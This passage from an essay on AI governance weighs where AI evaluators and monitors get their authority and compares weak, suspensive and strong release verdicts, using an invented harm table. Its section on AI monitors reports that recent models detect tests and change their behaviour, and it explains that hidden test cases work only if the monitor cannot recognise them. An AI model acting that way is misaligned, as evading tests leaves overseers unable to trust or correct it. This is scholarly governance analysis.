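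The choice of test matters even more. The same model might deceive people in 0.5% of ordinary conversations and 10% of those in which the tester has told it to succeed at any cost. Whether it meets a 2% limit depends on which conversations count, and that choice depends on how much protection people deserve against rare or malicious uses. An evaluator who thought the legal limit too lax could choose harsher tests, and a company could argue for gentler ones. Caputo uses the phrase "values laundering" for technical systems that hide such choices behind an appearance of neutrality. His own classification of agency decisions illustrates how hard it is to separate value judgments from technical ones. He puts value-laden trade-offs in a separate class from technical rules, but says that regulators writing technical rules must also decide how much cost a reduction in risk is worth.

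This objection shows that evaluators cannot avoid value judgements, but somebody else can make many of them in advance. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan before testing and justify any later change. A public body could approve the plan, including the definition of deception, the mix of conversations and the burden of proof. The evaluator would still have to decide whether a particular evasive answer counted as deceptive. Courts make similar decisions whenever they apply a statute, and Waldron does not object to that.

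### Where a monitor's standing could come from

A statute is the most direct source of democratic standing, because elected representatives decide what the monitor may do and can later change their minds. Existing laws give monitors rather little of this standing. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 California became the first American state to create a scheme to officially designate independent AI evaluators, but developers do not have to use them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, considers the legitimacy of Britain's AI Security Institute strained because it has no founding statute. The problem is tolerable at present because the institute cannot act on its findings, but it would be serious if ministers gave it a veto without asking Parliament.

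The wording of the statute also matters. Britain's government sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate that should achieve it. Members of Parliament don't need to be economists to see whether inflation is near the target. A law requiring an evaluator to stop models with "unacceptable" risks would set no such target, so the evaluator would decide alone which risks are acceptable, even though its authority came from an elected legislature.

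A contract gives an evaluator authority over the company that signed it. The directors agreed to the terms, so they cannot object to taking orders from an outsider. But they can consent only for the company, so the contract gives the evaluator no authority over rival developers or the public. The public also has no say if the company and the evaluator later agree to relax the contract's limits.

Publishing a monitor's reasons helps outsiders judge its verdict, and a right to challenge the verdict lets them act on that judgement. Neither gives the monitor a right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund called the inference from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy", and it remains a fallacy even when the expert explains herself well. Reasons and appeals work better as conditions on authority that the monitor gets from another source.

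Who can appeal also matters. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposed scheme, a company could dispute a finding before a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work. The public would receive a statement of the result and its limits but would have no comparable right to dispute it. This would correct needless stops more reliably than misses, because the company has reason to challenge a "stop" but nobody with the same rights has reason to challenge a "go". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls on regulators to provide places where a wider range of people can discuss and contest evaluations. Letting consumer groups or unions appeal against a "go" would be one way to do this.

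A panel of citizens chosen by lot could decide how much risk is acceptable, leaving the evaluator to measure it. Its members could hear, for example, that a limit of 1% would delay a useful medical model by six months, and say whether they would accept the delay. Such a panel has a better claim to speak for the public than a group of specialists, though only in the country its members come from. Opinion polls are a poor substitute. In a survey by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent evaluators, 56% of Americans said they would trust independent experts to develop safeguards for AI. The respondents expressed goodwill towards experts, but they did not choose the experts or hear about the safeguards' drawbacks.

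### When the monitor is itself an AI system

Lazar offers a test for whether a computer system holds power or is only a tool through which people exercise it. The system probably holds power if it can substantially affect people, could have acted otherwise and is not under anyone else's effective control. A monitor is a tool if an engineer can assess and reverse its halts, but it comes much closer to holding power if its halts are binding and nobody can follow its reasons.

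*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges because both apply general rules to cases the rule-makers did not foresee and must sometimes choose between equally plausible readings. A monitor instructed to stop "unreasonable risks" would make such choices thousands of times a day. Judges on a court can publish dissents when they disagree, but copies of the same model will tend to make the same choice everywhere. A questionable reading of the rule could therefore take effect at every company that uses the monitor before anyone objected.

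People control unelected experts in several ways. A central bank publishes its minutes, its governors answer questions from legislators, and politicians can replace them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that these checks normally back each other up. If the minutes are obscure, legislators can still question the governors and decide whether to keep them. But all three checks work only if the overseers can judge the work. If a system were far more capable than its overseers, they could not follow its records, assess its explanations or tell when to replace it, so the checks would fail together. A right to override the system would also be of little use, because the overseers could not tell when to exercise it.

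Rost writes about a hypothetical superintelligence with a role in government, and today's monitors have much narrower tasks. The engineer in the agent case can still read the log. But a monitor that follows an agent's whole run may rely on a pattern across thousands of commands that she has no time to check. Her position then begins to resemble the one Rost describes.

Keeping such a monitor advisory gives less protection than it appears to. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a secret formula that scored offenders' risk of committing another crime, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Rost thinks this compromise was workable because the judges could form their own view of the offender. But reviewers who know that a monitor is much better than they are, and who cannot tell its good verdicts from its bad ones, have little basis for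 rejecting any of them. Disclosing how the monitor works may not help either. Disclosure would have solved the problem in *Loomis*, where the formula was simple and was hidden only because it was a trade secret, but it does not stop a model from detecting tests and changing its behaviour, as Rost reports recent models do.

Overseers can still check a monitor without understanding it. They can examine what happened after its verdicts and insert hidden test cases, though the tests work only if the monitor cannot recognise them. Both methods are easier for halts than for permissions. Engineers can run a halted command on a copy of the database to see what it does, but they will rarely recheck the vast number of commands the monitor allowed. This is a reason to give an AI monitor more authority to halt commands than to approve them. A halt can also do harm, for instance if it disables a hospital's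 scheduling system, so it should expire or pass to a person after a short time.

Caputo's proposals for government agencies suggest another safeguard. He would treat a substantial update to an agency's AI system as a rule change that requires a new public procedure. By analogy, a company that retrained its monitor would have to test it again before making its halts binding, because the engineers had agreed to obey only the earlier version.

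### Weak, suspensive and strong verdicts on a release

In the release case, a weak verdict would let the board launch the model after publishing a reply to the evaluator. A suspensive verdict would delay the launch for, say, 60 days while a public body reconsidered the decision. A strong verdict would block the launch until the evaluator changed its verdict.

The table compares the three using invented figures. Evaluators issue 100 "stop" verdicts, half of them justified. The public body and a board with no special reason to hurry each judge 80% of these cases correctly. A board under commercial pressure releases 80% of the models, whether or not they are dangerous. Permanently holding back a safe model does 1 unit of harm, delaying it for 60 days does 0.2, and releasing a dangerous one does *H*.

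| Design | Dangerous models released | Safe models released late | Safe models held back for good | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, unhurried board | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10*H* + 10 |
| Weak, board under pressure | 40 | 0 | 10 | 40*H* + 10 |
| Suspensive | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10*H* + 18 |
| Strong | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The best argument for weak verdicts is that the evaluator needs very little standing to issue them, because it takes no decision away from anyone. Its mistakes also do less damage, since a board that spots a bad test can say so and proceed. The constitutional lawyer Rosalind Dixon argues that weak review by courts can improve outcomes even in the healthy democracies Waldron describes, though she allows that more dysfunctional ones may need strong review. The table supports her argument as long as the board is unhurried, because the number of dangerous models let through is then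 no higher with a weak verdict than with a suspensive one, and the weak verdict avoids the delay.

But a weak verdict tends to fail when commercial pressure is greatest. A board can easily follow an evaluator's advice about a minor product. If a rival is about to launch and the company has promised investors a new flagship model, the board may prefer to publish an awkward reply and release the model anyway. British declarations of incompatibility usually lead to reform, but Parliament resisted the one on prisoners' votes, an issue on which feelings ran high. Ministers who ignore a declaration also have to face voters and perhaps the court in Strasbourg, whereas a board that ignores its evaluator may face nobody. In the table, the board under pressure releases four times as many dangerous models as an unhurried one. A suspensive verdict is then better whenever releasing a dangerous model is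 more than about a quarter as bad as losing a safe one.

Suspensive verdicts counter pressure by removing the benefit of rushing. They also give an unelected body less power than a veto would, because the evaluator can only delay a decision that somebody else makes. Britain's unelected House of Lords has this kind of power over the elected House of Commons. It can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them permanently.

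The European Union has a milder version. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed EU law deals with something better left to individual countries. If objections reach a third of the available votes, the European Commission must review the proposal, though it may keep it unchanged. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal about the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it. The Commission cited a lack of support among member governments and did not accept that the parliaments were right. Rost concludes that the objection succeeded only because the politics already favoured withdrawal. Some lawyers have complained that the parliaments mostly attacked the proposal's merits, which they were not supposed to judge under the procedure. An evaluator with a power of delay might likewise be tempted to suspend a safe model because it dislikes the company's plans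 for it.

The length of the delay needs care. With new models arriving every two months, a 60-day hold could erase most of a company's lead over its rivals, and a 90-day hold might last until the model was out of date. If the hold expires automatically, officials who want to avoid a fight can let it lapse.

The argument for strong verdicts is that some mistakes cannot be undone, and a 60-day hold gives no protection if the model is still dangerous when the hold expires. In the table, a strong verdict does less harm than a suspensive one once releasing a dangerous model is more than 3.2 times as bad as losing a safe one. That threshold would rise to about 15 if the body that reconsiders were right 95% of the time instead of 80%. Waldron's objection has little force here because a strong verdict against a company does not overrule an elected body.

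AI companies are not elected, but that does not entitle a private evaluator to veto what the public may use. American drug regulation separates testing from approval. Pharmaceutical companies run the trials and pay fees towards the review, but a public agency decides whether the drug may be sold. A binding verdict on AI could work the same way. The evaluator would measure how often the model deceives people, and a public authority would issue the order. That authority would need enough technical staff to question the evaluator's report. Otherwise it would approve whatever the evaluator recommended, which would give the evaluator a veto in practice.
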